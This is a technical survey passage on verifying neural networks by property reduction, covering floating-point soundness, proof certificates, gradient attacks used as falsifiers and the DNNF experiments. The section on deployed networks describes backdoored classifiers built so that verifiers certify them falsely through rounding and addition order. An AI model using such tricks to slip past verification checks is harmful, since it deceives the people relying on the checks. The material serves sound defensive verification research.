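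A verifier would need to know the distribution of inputs and calculate the probability of the whole violation region. The suffix could still test whether each sampled input is a violation. If 3,000 independent random inputs produce no violations, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is a statistical guarantee, not a proof, and it applies only to the distribution sampled.

NNV, a tool in the 2025 contest, included a related statistical method for larger networks. According to the tool's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the method provides only probabilistic guarantees. It gives an uncertain answer about whether an ordinary property holds, while the 5% requirement is a property about probability.

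### Behaviour over time

The unsupported cruise-control properties concern a network that repeatedly sets a car's acceleration. Each acceleration changes the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, which become inputs to the network's next decision. Shriver and colleagues suggest that future work could handle this by unrolling the loop, using one copy of the network for each step.

In a simplified model with steps of 0.1 seconds, the new gap is the old gap minus 0.1 times the closing speed. The new closing speed is the old one plus 0.1 times the acceleration that the network chooses. Linear layers can compute both updates, so 50 copies of the network joined by such layers cover five seconds. If the gap must never fall below 10 metres, a violation can occur at any of the 50 steps, which gives 50 disjuncts. The query for step t needs only the first t copies, but the 50 queries together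 contain 1,275 copies. Any violation found is a real failure of the model within five seconds, while a proof covers only those five seconds.

For unlimited time, one needs an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left, and suppose that the controller moves it by

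N(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

at each step. The next position is x + N(x) = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the next position lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the vehicle stays within the original interval forever. This needs only a one-step property with two disjuncts, "x + N(x) > 1" and "x + N(x) < −1". Finding a suitable set is usually much harder. If the one-step property fails, the vehicle might never reach the state where it fails, or another set might work.

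The 2025 competition included this kind of problem in its cersyve benchmark, which contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each model combines the controller, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, which is a network that marks the supposedly safe states. The verifier must show that the marked states satisfy the safety constraint and that the system stays among them.

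Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, checks the stability of a controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should decrease as the system settles. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions. A proof therefore covers only the learned dynamics. Extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error and enough margin in the proof to allow for that error.

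## When the reduced problem is exactly equivalent to the original

The proof that the reduced problems are equivalid with the original has one step that works only if there are gaps between numbers, as in computer arithmetic, and another that works only if there are none, as with the real numbers. The resulting discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can matter because an "unsat" answer has to cover every permitted input.

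### Strict inequalities

For the property y ≤ 1, a violation is an output y > 1, but the suffix can test only non-strict inequalities. The reduction therefore searches for y ≥ c, where c is the next number above 1 that the computer can represent. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a common format for networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Numbers between 1 and 2 are therefore 2⁻²³ apart, so c is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012.

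If y is a 32-bit number, this loses nothing, because y cannot lie strictly between 1 and c. Shriver and colleagues prove this step by showing that a value between 1 and c would contradict the choice of c. The argument fails over the real numbers. An output of 1.00000006 violates the property, but its suffix score, max(0, c − y), is about 0.00000006, so the reduced network predicts "no violation". Moving c closer to 1 doesn't help, because there is always a real number between them. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their assumption can fail for the reals. It holds for IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

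No other suffix made of ReLUs could fix this, because its score would also be a continuous function of the outputs. The outputs 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on are all violations, so an exact score would be 0 at each of them and, by continuity, at their limit, 1, which obeys the property. Counting only positive scores as violations would avoid this but cause the same problem for non-strict inequalities such as y ≥ 1. DroNet's disjunct "P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5°" contains one inequality of each kind, so neither convention represents it exactly over the reals.

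A solver that works over the reals is still useful. If it returns "sat", it has found an input for which y ≥ c, which violates the original property. If it returns "unsat", it has proved that y < 1 + 2⁻²³, which is slightly weaker than the original property.

To prove the original property, the user can leave the constant at 1 and search for y ≥ 1. An "unsat" result shows that y is always below 1, which implies y ≤ 1. But a "sat" result may come from a point where y = 1, which doesn't violate the property. For example, the first section's network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) satisfies y ≤ 1 on the unit square, but it reaches 1 at (1, 1), so the search returns "sat" and cannot prove the property.

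The width of the gap depends on the constant. Near DroNet's limit of 5 degrees, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. Next to 0, the gap is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 10⁻⁴⁵. Numbers this close to 0 are called subnormal, and some runtimes replace subnormal results with 0 (Murray, 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*).

This matters when a property compares two scores. In the Fashion-MNIST example, the unit that checks whether "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker" computes max(0, pullover − sneaker + 2⁻¹⁴⁹). If the scores tie, the result should be 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which means "no violation". A runtime that replaces subnormal numbers with zero returns 0 instead, which falsely indicates a violation. Adding the constant to one score before subtracting the other has the same effect, because 3.1 + 2⁻¹⁴⁹ rounds to 3.1.

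### Rounding inside the suffix

Strict inequalities cause problems only within one step of a limit, but rounding can cause larger errors when a suffix unit combines several outputs. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) are 2 apart, so 16,777,216 + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds down to 16,777,216.

Suppose a disjunct requires y₁ + y₂ ≤ 16,777,216 and the outputs are 16,777,216 and 1. The sum exceeds the limit by 1, but the suffix unit returns 0, as if the inequality held. If the other inequalities in the disjunct hold, the result is a false violation.

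The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the disjunct requires y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 16,777,218 and the outputs are 16,777,216, 3 and −1. The exact sum equals the limit, so the inequality holds. But adding the first two outputs gives 16,777,219, which rounds up to 16,777,220. Subtracting 1 gives 16,777,219 again, which rounds up again. The unit therefore returns 2, and the network misses a violation.

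| Condition for a violation | Exact sum | 32-bit sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₂ ≤ 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 | False violation |
| y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,220 | Missed violation |

The result depends on the order of the additions. In the first example, if the runtime starts with the bias, it computes −16,777,216 + 1 = −16,777,215 exactly. Adding 16,777,216 then gives the correct excess of 1.

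Scores this large are rare, but small scores also have rounding errors, which are smaller because they scale with the size of the numbers. Rounding errors also accumulate in long sums. The L1 ball for DAVE in the previous section requires adding up the absolute changes of 30,000 inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error of such a sum is about 0.2%, so an input that exceeds its budget by less than that could appear to be within it.

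Many suffix units avoid the problem. A unit that compares one output with one constant, as both of DroNet's units do, computes y − b. As long as the runtime keeps subnormal numbers, the rounded result is 0 only when y = b and otherwise has the correct sign. The last layer is also safe, because adding non-negative numbers cannot round a positive total down to 0.

The constants may still need rounding. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a frame with exactly that collision probability would pass the suffix's test for P ≤ 0.1.

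These errors affect a falsifier that runs the suffix on ordinary hardware. A verifier that treats the suffix as an exact formula avoids them, but the gap beside each strict inequality then affects it.

### Fixed and unbounded inputs

The published proof of equivalence does not cover fixed inputs, for which the prefix has a zero weight and therefore no inverse. Setting uᵢ = 0 for every fixed input and using the usual formula for the others repairs the proof. For example, if x₁ must be 0.4 and x₂ may range from 0 to 1, the prefix maps the hypercube point (0, 0.7) to the input (0.4, 0.7).

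In an extreme case, a sample query in Roy and colleagues' paper requires each of the network's ten inputs to be at least 0 and at most 0, perhaps by mistake. The prefix then has only zero weights and maps every point in the hypercube to the same input, so running the network once answers the query.

An input without a finite bound is a more serious problem. If a property requires only x ≥ 0, the prefix computes 0 + ∞·u, which is infinite for every positive u and "not a number", the floating-point value for undefined results, at u = 0. Some implementations of max(0, z) return 0 when z is not a number, so a suffix could compute that every inequality is satisfied.

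Replacing infinity with the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, makes the prefix finite but useless for a search, because half of the values of u would produce inputs above 1.7 × 10³⁸. A bound from the application, such as the highest speed a sensor can report, makes more sense, but a proof then covers only that range. The DNNV variant has no prefix, so it can leave an input unbounded if the verifier allows this.

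### Inputs that the prefix skips

Even with finite bounds, a prefix that runs in floating-point arithmetic may not reach every permitted input. For an input between −1 and 1, the prefix computes x = 2u − 1, with u between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, it produces only about 25 million of the about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1. The values of u just above 0.5 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the smallest positive x is 2⁻²³, and the prefix cannot produce smaller positive inputs such as 2⁻³⁰.

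Every skipped value is within 2⁻²⁴ of one that the prefix can produce, so a falsifier loses little. But a proof that covers every 32-bit u does not cover every 32-bit x. This problem does not arise over the reals, because u = (x + 1)/2 always exists.

The argument for strict inequalities therefore depends on a finite number format, while the argument for the prefix depends on exact real arithmetic. DroNet's prefix avoids this conflict because it leaves the pixels unchanged. Over the reals, the equivalence is exact if the negated property contains no strict inequalities, as when the original property is y < 1. Otherwise, as when the original property is y ≤ 1, the equivalence is exact only up to the small gaps described above.

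Rounding can also push an input outside its box. If x may range from −16,777,216 to 3, the width is 16,777,219, which rounds to 16,777,220. At u = 1 the prefix returns 4. The suffix no longer contains the rows for the simple bounds, so it cannot detect the error.

### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

The errors described so far come from the added layers, but the original network also rounds its results when it runs. Most solvers instead treat it as a function on real numbers. (VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a query's author to authorise this explicitly.) A property proved for the real-valued network can therefore fail for the deployed one.

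*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it bounds the outputs of the real-valued network, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format, hardware and the order in which it adds numbers.

Handwritten-digit classifiers built with hidden backdoors show the difference. One backdoor uses a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The neuron changes the classifier's predictions in only one of the two formats, reducing accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

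Other backdoors depend on the order of addition. One neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. A similar backdoor made a classifier's accuracy depend on how many images it processed together. In PyTorch on a graphics processor (GPU), accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten.

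Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the images as robust. All eight missed both the backdoor that depended on the number format and the one with 512 ones. The second result is less alarming in practice, because none of the eight environments they tried triggered that backdoor. But an easier version, which four of the verifiers also missed, did activate in one environment.

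Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing the real-valued network. If the deployed network always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order and rounding rules to get valid bounds. Otherwise it must allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

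Murray asked whether a conservative verifier might have enough margin to cover rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has formally verified code and computes with exact fractions. It certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the permitted distance from the image and L is an upper bound on how quickly the lead can change with distance. Since L is usually too high, the certifier rejects some robust images.

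For three ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At commonly used distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, an attack found no image that refuted a certificate.

Murray then added an extra bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and added biases to the output layer to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic, this barely changes the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. Errors like this accumulate in the output layer. Murray made similar changes to the other two classifiers, with biases of three and four million.

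| Classifier | Permitted distance | Certificates refuted | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered digit classifier still had an accuracy of 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack may have missed some counterexamples, so the true numbers of false certificates could be higher.

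Both groups had to modify networks deliberately to get serious failures, which suggests that the main danger is a network from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin, and a solver that returns only "unsat" does not report the margin.

### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is to search for near-violations as well. If each output of the deployed network differs from its real-valued counterpart by at most δ on every permitted input, the user can loosen each inequality in the disjunct to allow for that difference. For an inequality with several outputs, the allowance is δ times the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients.

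With δ = 0.001, DroNet's left-steering disjunct becomes S ≤ −4.999° and P ≤ 0.101. If a solver proves that the real-valued network never produces such outputs, the deployed network cannot steer left by more than 5 degrees while its collision probability is at most 0.1. However, these looser bounds make some true properties impossible to prove.

The difficult part is finding a δ that is valid for the whole input region. Murray derives such limits for networks of fully connected layers and adds them to the certifier's test. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the counterexamples refuted. It certifies fewer images than the old one, but the drop is small except on CIFAR-10. The theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, which includes ReLU but excludes the sigmoid.

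Another approach is to verify the network's code as an ordinary program, including each floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 tasks. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo wrongly declared ten properties true. This approach removes the mismatch between real and floating-point numbers, but the tools still fail on most tasks.

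### Checking a reported violation

False violations are easy to remove. If the solver returns a point u, the user applies the prefix to get x and rounds x to a value that the system could receive. For example, a camera may provide only 256 brightness levels. The user then checks that x meets the original pre-condition, runs the original network on x and tests the original post-condition. This check uses neither the suffix nor the solver, so their errors cannot affect its result.

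DNNV performs the last part of this check automatically, and the organisers of the 2025 competition took a similar precaution. Tools were supposed to submit both the input and the output of each counterexample, but some outputs were missing or did not match the network's. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers ignored all submitted outputs and recalculated them with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX models.

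If a candidate fails the check, the property remains undecided. The solver may have stopped at a false violation when a real one was nearby, so it should continue the search or return "unknown". The result of the check holds only for the environment where the user runs it. The backdoored classifier whose accuracy depended on the batch size could pass a test with batches of ten and fail with single images. For DroNet, the most reliable test uses the drone's hardware and software.

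### What a certificate adds to "unsat"

Running the network on a single input cannot confirm an "unsat" answer. If each of DroNet's 40,000 pixels has 256 possible levels, the number of possible frames has about 96,330 digits. Testing a few million of them would provide almost no evidence about the rest.

Complexity theory suggests that this difference is fundamental. Szász and colleagues note that verification methods for ReLU networks solve an NP-complete problem. A "sat" answer always has a short proof, the violating input. Nobody knows whether every "unsat" answer has one too, but most complexity theorists believe that some do not.

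A solver can still record its reasoning in a proof certificate, which a simpler program can check. Take the network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the unit square again, and suppose that its output must stay below 1.2. The solver splits the search for y ≥ 1.2 into the two phases of the ReLU. In the flat phase, y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.2. In the sloping phase, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and adding four inequalities gives a contradiction:

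```
 -y            <= -1.2    output at least 1.2
  y - x1 - x2  <= -1      sloping phase of the ReLU
      x1       <=  1      x1 at most 1
           x2  <=  1      x2 at most 1
 ----------------------
  0            <= -0.2    impossible
```

The certificate lists the two phases and the inequalities to add in each. In general, a certificate may also specify non-negative numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a combination exists for every contradictory list of non-strict linear inequalities. The checker only has to confirm that the phases cover all cases and that the sums are correct, which it can do with exact fractions and without repeating the solver's search.

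This protects against bugs and rounding errors in the solver, but a certificate can be very large, because a network with k ReLUs may require up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases. A certificate also applies only to the query the solver received. If the reduction omitted a disjunct or made the input box too small, the original property could be false even if every certificate were valid. A full proof for DroNet would need a certificate for each of its two disjuncts, and a separate check that the disjuncts and their boxes cover every violation.

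A certificate about real numbers also doesn't cover the deployed network. Murray tested a certifier that had verified code and used exact arithmetic, and it still issued false certificates. A proof that covers floating-point execution needs a precise definition of what the model file computes. Roy and colleagues say that the lack of a formal semantics in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB hindered the development of certificates. Version 2.0 gives queries a precise meaning, but it relies on the model format to define the network's computation, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

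## Searching for the violation with adversarial attacks

An attack on a reduced network starts at a point u in the unit hypercube and tries to change the predicted class from 0 to 1. The output for class 1 is always 0, so the attack can succeed only by lowering the suffix score s to 0. Most attacks lower s by following its gradient, the rate at which s changes with each input.

### Following the gradient of the score

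Each inequality in the disjunct adds max(0, aⱼ·z − bⱼ) to the score. If the inequality holds with room to spare, this term stays at 0 under small changes and contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient is therefore

∇s = the sum of ∇(aⱼ·z) over the inequalities that currently fail.

For DroNet's left-steering disjunct, a frame with a predicted steering angle of −3° and collision probability of 0.05 fails only the steering condition, so the attack changes pixels only to lower the angle. At −7° and 0.3, only the probability condition fails, so the attack lowers the probability instead. At −3° and 0.3, both conditions fail, and the attack follows the sum of the two gradients.

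Backpropagation computes ∇s by working backwards through the suffix, the original network and the prefix. The prefix multiplies the gradient for input i by the width ubᵢ − lbᵢ.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of fixed size in every coordinate, using only the sign of the gradient. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps but can start from a random point, so running it again may give a different result. After each step, the attack projects the point back into the permitted region. In the unit hypercube, this means replacing any coordinate below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.

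The small network from earlier, max(0, x₁ − x₂), shows why the projection matters. A violation is an input in [0,5]² with an output of at least 0.9 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A step of 0.1 in the hypercube moves each input by 0.5. Starting from (3, 1), an attack with this step size takes the following path:

| Input x | Output y | x₁ + x₂ | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
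| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third step would have reached (1.5, −0.5), but the projection moved x₂ back to 0. Without the projection, the output would have been 2 and the inputs would have summed to 1, giving a score of 0. The attack would then have reported a false violation, because the suffix has no row for x₂ ≥ 0.

Whether the attack finds a violation also depends on its step size. From (3.2, 1), the same attack reaches (1.2, 0), where the sum is too large, and then (0.7, 0), where the output is too small. It alternates between these two points forever. With smaller steps, it would find the violations between them.

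### Where the gradient fails

Several difficulties follow from the formula for s and the shape of the network. They are derivations, not measurements from the 2021 experiments.

The gradient can vanish inside the original network. When the attack starts at (1, 3), x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the small network's ReLU is flat and the network outputs 0. The attack can still lower the sum of the inputs, so it moves to (0, 1), where s = 0.9. Only the output condition now fails, but small changes to the inputs don't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the attack stops.

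With small enough steps, an attack on this network succeeds from any point with x₁ > x₂ and gets stuck from any point with x₁ < x₂. A random start therefore works about half the time, and ten independent starts all fail about once in a thousand. Restarts help much less if only a tiny part of the input region leads to a violation.

The loss function can also shrink the gradient. Many attacks don't minimise s directly. They maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. With outputs s and 0, the probability of class 0 is e^s/(e^s + 1), so the loss and its derivative are

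L = ln(1 + e^(−s)) and dL/ds = −1/(1 + e^s).

The derivative is negative, so raising the loss lowers s, as intended. But its size falls quickly as s grows:

| Score s | dL/ds | DroNet frame with this left-steering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | steering −5°, low collision probability |
| 2 | −0.119 | steering −3°, low collision probability |
| 20 | −0.0000000021 | steering 15°, low collision probability |

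In exact arithmetic, a shrinking gradient does not affect attacks that use only its sign, because every coordinate shrinks by the same factor. It can affect them in 32-bit arithmetic. Software may compute dL/ds by subtracting 1 from the probability of class 0. Once s exceeds about 17.3, that probability rounds to 1 and the derivative becomes exactly 0. An attack on the left-steering disjunct would then have no direction to follow from any frame where the network steers right by more than about 12.3 degrees.

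Measuring the angle in radians avoids this problem. A frame with a steering angle of 15 degrees and a low collision probability then scores 0.35, and the derivative is −0.41. The attack could also minimise s itself, whose gradient doesn't pass through the exponential.

Units also affect the direction of the attack when several inequalities fail. Suppose a frame has a steering angle of −3° and a collision probability of 0.3, and brightening one pixel raises the angle at a rate of 2 degrees per unit of brightness and lowers the probability at a rate of 0.5. With the angle in degrees, the pixel's gradient is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the attack darkens the pixel. With the angle in radians, the gradient is about 0.035 − 0.5 = −0.465, so the attack brightens it.

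Since units do not affect where the score is zero, a user can rescale each inequality by the typical range of its outputs.

Some violation sets have no interior, so even the smallest step in some direction leaves the set. Suppose a disjunct requires x₁ + x₂ = 1, written as two inequalities. Together, the inequalities add |x₁ + x₂ − 1| to the score. The gradient points towards the line, but a step of fixed size will usually jump over it. If the whole query allows it, the user can replace x₂ with 1 − x₁ and search over one input instead of two.

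In the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logic puzzles, every input must be exactly 0 or 1. The projection helps because it can place an input exactly on either bound. But a penalty on an input's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 pulls 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1, whether or not those values solve the puzzle.

### The logical loss of DL2

An attack can also use a numerical loss for the original condition without turning it into network layers. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, present a system that translates logical constraints into such losses. It can search for an input that satisfies a constraint or train a network to satisfy one. The main rules are:

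| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(0, t − t′) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |
| t ≠ t′ | a positive constant if t = t′, otherwise 0 |

The loss is 0 exactly when the constraint holds. For a conjunction of "≤" inequalities, it is the same function as the suffix score, so an attack that minimises either gets the same gradients.

The two methods treat strict inequalities differently. DL2 translates t < t′ as "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′", so a tie adds the positive constant to the loss. This jump lets the loss represent the strict inequality exactly over the real numbers, which no ReLU suffix can do. However, the jump gives an optimiser no useful gradient, and *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) reports that the size of the constant has little influence.

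DL2 also does not need disjunctive normal form. Ignoring the strictness of the steering bounds, its loss for DroNet's whole negated rule is

max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, S + 5) × max(0, 5 − S).

A violation on either side makes one factor of the product 0. For a formula of 20 brackets with two alternatives each, the loss is a sum of 20 products, whereas the expanded formula has over a million disjuncts.

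One weakness of the product is that its slope is 0 when the drone flies exactly straight ahead (S = 0), because it equals 25 − S² between −5 and 5 degrees. The gradient then doesn't indicate which way to change the steering. The separate left and right suffixes have slopes of 1 and −1 at S = 0. In practice S will rarely be exactly 0, but the product's slope is also small nearby.

Fischer and colleagues discuss a different zero-gradient problem in an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic. It uses max(0, x₀ + x₁ − 1) to make two numbers between 0 and 1 both equal 1, but the gradient of this expression is zero at (0.2, 0.2). DL2 uses |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which has a slope of −1 in both coordinates at that point.

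Fischer and colleagues also report that a loss is hard to optimise when its terms have different scales. Their example adds the amount by which an input leaves its permitted neighbourhood to the amount by which a class score exceeds a threshold. The two amounts differ in magnitude, and simple gradient methods greedily optimise only one of them. They therefore remove certain input constraints from the loss and enforce them by projection. This works for any convex set with an efficient projection, including line segments and L1, L2 and L∞ balls. Projection can therefore handle the L2 ball, which is an obstacle to property reduction.

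When searching, DL2 extracts only the box constraints and gives them to L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that handles such bounds directly and estimates curvature from past gradients. One query is for a picture that a classifier labels as a truck and whose largest pixel difference from a given picture of a deer is between 5 and 25. Extracting the 6,144 inequalities that bound the pixels leaves only 11 terms in the loss. In property reduction, the prefix likewise keeps such bounds out of the loss.

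Fischer and colleagues tested 18 query templates on five image datasets, with ten versions of each query per dataset and a two-minute limit. DL2 usually found a solution, and most searches finished within 40 seconds. The unsolved queries may have had no solutions, so the experiment doesn't establish a failure rate. It also used different queries and networks from the DNNF experiment, so the results don't show which method is better.

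*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a common language for DL2 and similar systems so that researchers can compare the systems' losses. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a position paper, proposes aiming attacks at rules about recognisable concepts instead of only at the predicted class. It treats ordinary adversarial attacks as a special case and argues that adding concepts can shrink the search space.

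### Fuzzing with a pass-or-fail test

A fuzzer generates many inputs, often by altering earlier ones, and checks each result. The suffix can provide this check even if the fuzzer never uses a gradient. In the 2021 experiments, TensorFuzz used the suffix as a pass-or-fail test.

This test treats a DroNet frame that misses the forbidden region by 0.001 degrees the same as one that misses it by 17 degrees, so it cannot guide the search. But it also avoids vanishing gradients and badly matched units. A fast fuzzer would soon find a violation in the small two-input example, but random inputs would almost never find one in the first section's ten-input network.

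TensorFuzz is coverage-guided, meaning it favours inputs that produce new patterns of activity in the network. These patterns may lead to a violation, but many can be unrelated to the property.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which tests control systems with neural controllers against requirements on their behaviour over time. It combines coverage with a score for how strongly each run satisfies the requirement, where a negative score means a violation. An inner loop makes small changes to the input to lower the score, while an outer loop keeps inputs that increase coverage, so the search can follow a promising direction and still explore others.

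### The DNNF experiment of 2021

Shriver and colleagues tested the reduction with six falsifiers: L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, PGD and TensorFuzz. The L-BFGS attack uses a general-purpose optimiser. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current point, moves to where that linear version would change class, and repeats.

Shriver and colleagues chose the first four attacks because two surveys covered them and the CleverHans library implemented them. They added PGD to test the value of random starts. PGD could restart until it found a violation or ran out of time, whereas the other four attacks ran only once per problem. All the attacks used the library's default settings, except for a few settings that the reduced problem required changing. According to the instructions for repeating the study, the user must give L-BFGS a target output and set DeepFool to consider two classes.

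The four general verifiers were Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and ERAN with its DeepZono method. Shriver and colleagues also considered ReluDiff for the comparisons between two networks. Each job could use eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory for up to one hour. The measured times include both rewriting the property and searching.

The five benchmarks covered networks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Problems | Requirement | Result |
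|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 37 | Limits on the scores of a collision-avoidance network | Falsifiers added 3 violations to those the verifiers found |
| DAVE | 100 | The output of a driving network stays in range near an image | Falsifiers 82, verifiers 33 |
| MNIST | 20 | Two digit scores are closer to each other than to a third | Falsifiers 20, verifiers 17 |
| DroNet | 10 | Small steering angle when the collision probability is in a given range | Falsifiers 10, verifiers 0 |
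| CIFAR-EQ | 291 | Two image classifiers agree | Only the falsifiers could run, and they found violations |

Together, the falsifiers found every violation that the verifiers found, but no falsifier was best on every benchmark. TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but found nothing on DAVE, whose networks have 30,000. Shriver and colleagues suggest that the larger input space was too difficult to cover with random fuzzing.

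On DAVE, BIM found 74 violations, PGD 73 and FGSM 69. FGSM takes only one step, so many of these violations were probably easy to find. On MNIST, BIM, PGD and TensorFuzz each found violations of all 20 properties. On DroNet, BIM and PGD found violations of all ten properties, while many of the other falsifiers performed poorly.

CIFAR-EQ compared a convolutional network of 62,464 neurons with a ResNet-18 of more than 588,000. Of its 291 properties, 91 covered the entire input domain and 200 covered the neighbourhoods of particular images. PGD found the most violations. BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found a violation that no other falsifier found, which supports Shriver and colleagues' recommendation to run several falsifiers in parallel and stop when one finds a violation.

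Among successful searches, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds across all benchmarks and falsifiers. An attack that found one violation in five seconds and missed 50 others would therefore lower the median. On the tiny ACAS Xu networks, Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers. On DAVE, the falsifiers were about ten times faster than the verifiers, even on problems where a verifier succeeded.

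### From 10,277 to 82,669 neurons

The DAVE benchmark applied the same 50 properties to two networks, one with 10,277 neurons and the other with 82,669.

On the smaller network, Neurify found 33 violations and timed out on the other 17 problems. Reluplex did not support the network's convolutional layers, Planet timed out on every problem, and ERAN finished but proved none of the properties. Four of the six falsifiers found violations, and each found more than Neurify.

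No verifier found a violation on the larger network. Neurify ran out of memory, and ERAN timed out on 34 of the 50 problems. Three falsifiers did find violations there. They found at least 32, because the falsifiers found 82 in total and the smaller network had only 50 problems. The falsifiers' median time rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

DeepFool, however, went from finding 44 violations to finding none. Shriver and colleagues suspect its default settings, but the experiment doesn't establish whether changing them would restore its results. They left a systematic study of what affects the falsifiers' performance to future work. The nearly constant median doesn't reflect DeepFool's failures on the larger network, because it includes only successful searches.

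### What the comparison could measure

The experiment shows that existing attacks can find violations of properties they could not previously handle, most clearly with DroNet. The results provide much less evidence about how reduction compares with other ways of checking the same property.

Such a comparison would run the same attack twice, once on the reduced network and once with a loss written directly for the original property. For a single disjunct, the direct loss could equal the suffix score. Any difference would then come from the choice of loss, the settings or the extra layers' added computation. Shriver and colleagues instead compared attacks on reduced networks with verifiers published between 2017 and 2020.

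The verifiers may also have benefited from reduction, because Shriver and colleagues ran them through DNNV, which performs its own version of reduction. The experiment therefore did not compare reduced problems with unreduced ones.

Several of the verifiers' failures came mainly from their own limitations rather than the difficulty of finding a violation. They did not support DroNet's residual blocks, in which a connection skips some layers, and none of the five accepted the joined networks in CIFAR-EQ. Planet crashed on almost 20% of the problems and found no violations on any benchmark. ERAN's method was designed to prove properties and could not return violations. Reluplex found violations only on ACAS Xu, so all the verifiers' successes on DAVE and MNIST came from Neurify.

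Shriver and colleagues also created the MNIST, DroNet and CIFAR-EQ problems, to cover types of property and network that earlier benchmarks lacked. The totals therefore do not estimate how often attacks would succeed on a typical collection of problems.

The scoring could not give credit for proofs, because Shriver and colleagues removed problems known to have no violation before counting. That left 37 problems for ACAS Xu. Kaulen and colleagues report that the usual version of that benchmark has 186 pairs of a property and a network. If the experiment began with the same pairs, it excluded 149 on which a verifier could have proved that the property holds, which no falsifier can do.

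Shriver and colleagues calculated the portfolio results by running each method separately, combining the violations and taking the fastest time for each. A real portfolio of six falsifiers would need enough resources to run all six at once to match those times. The experiment is useful evidence about the tools of 2021, but it doesn't show that attacks outperform current verifiers.

### Later falsifiers

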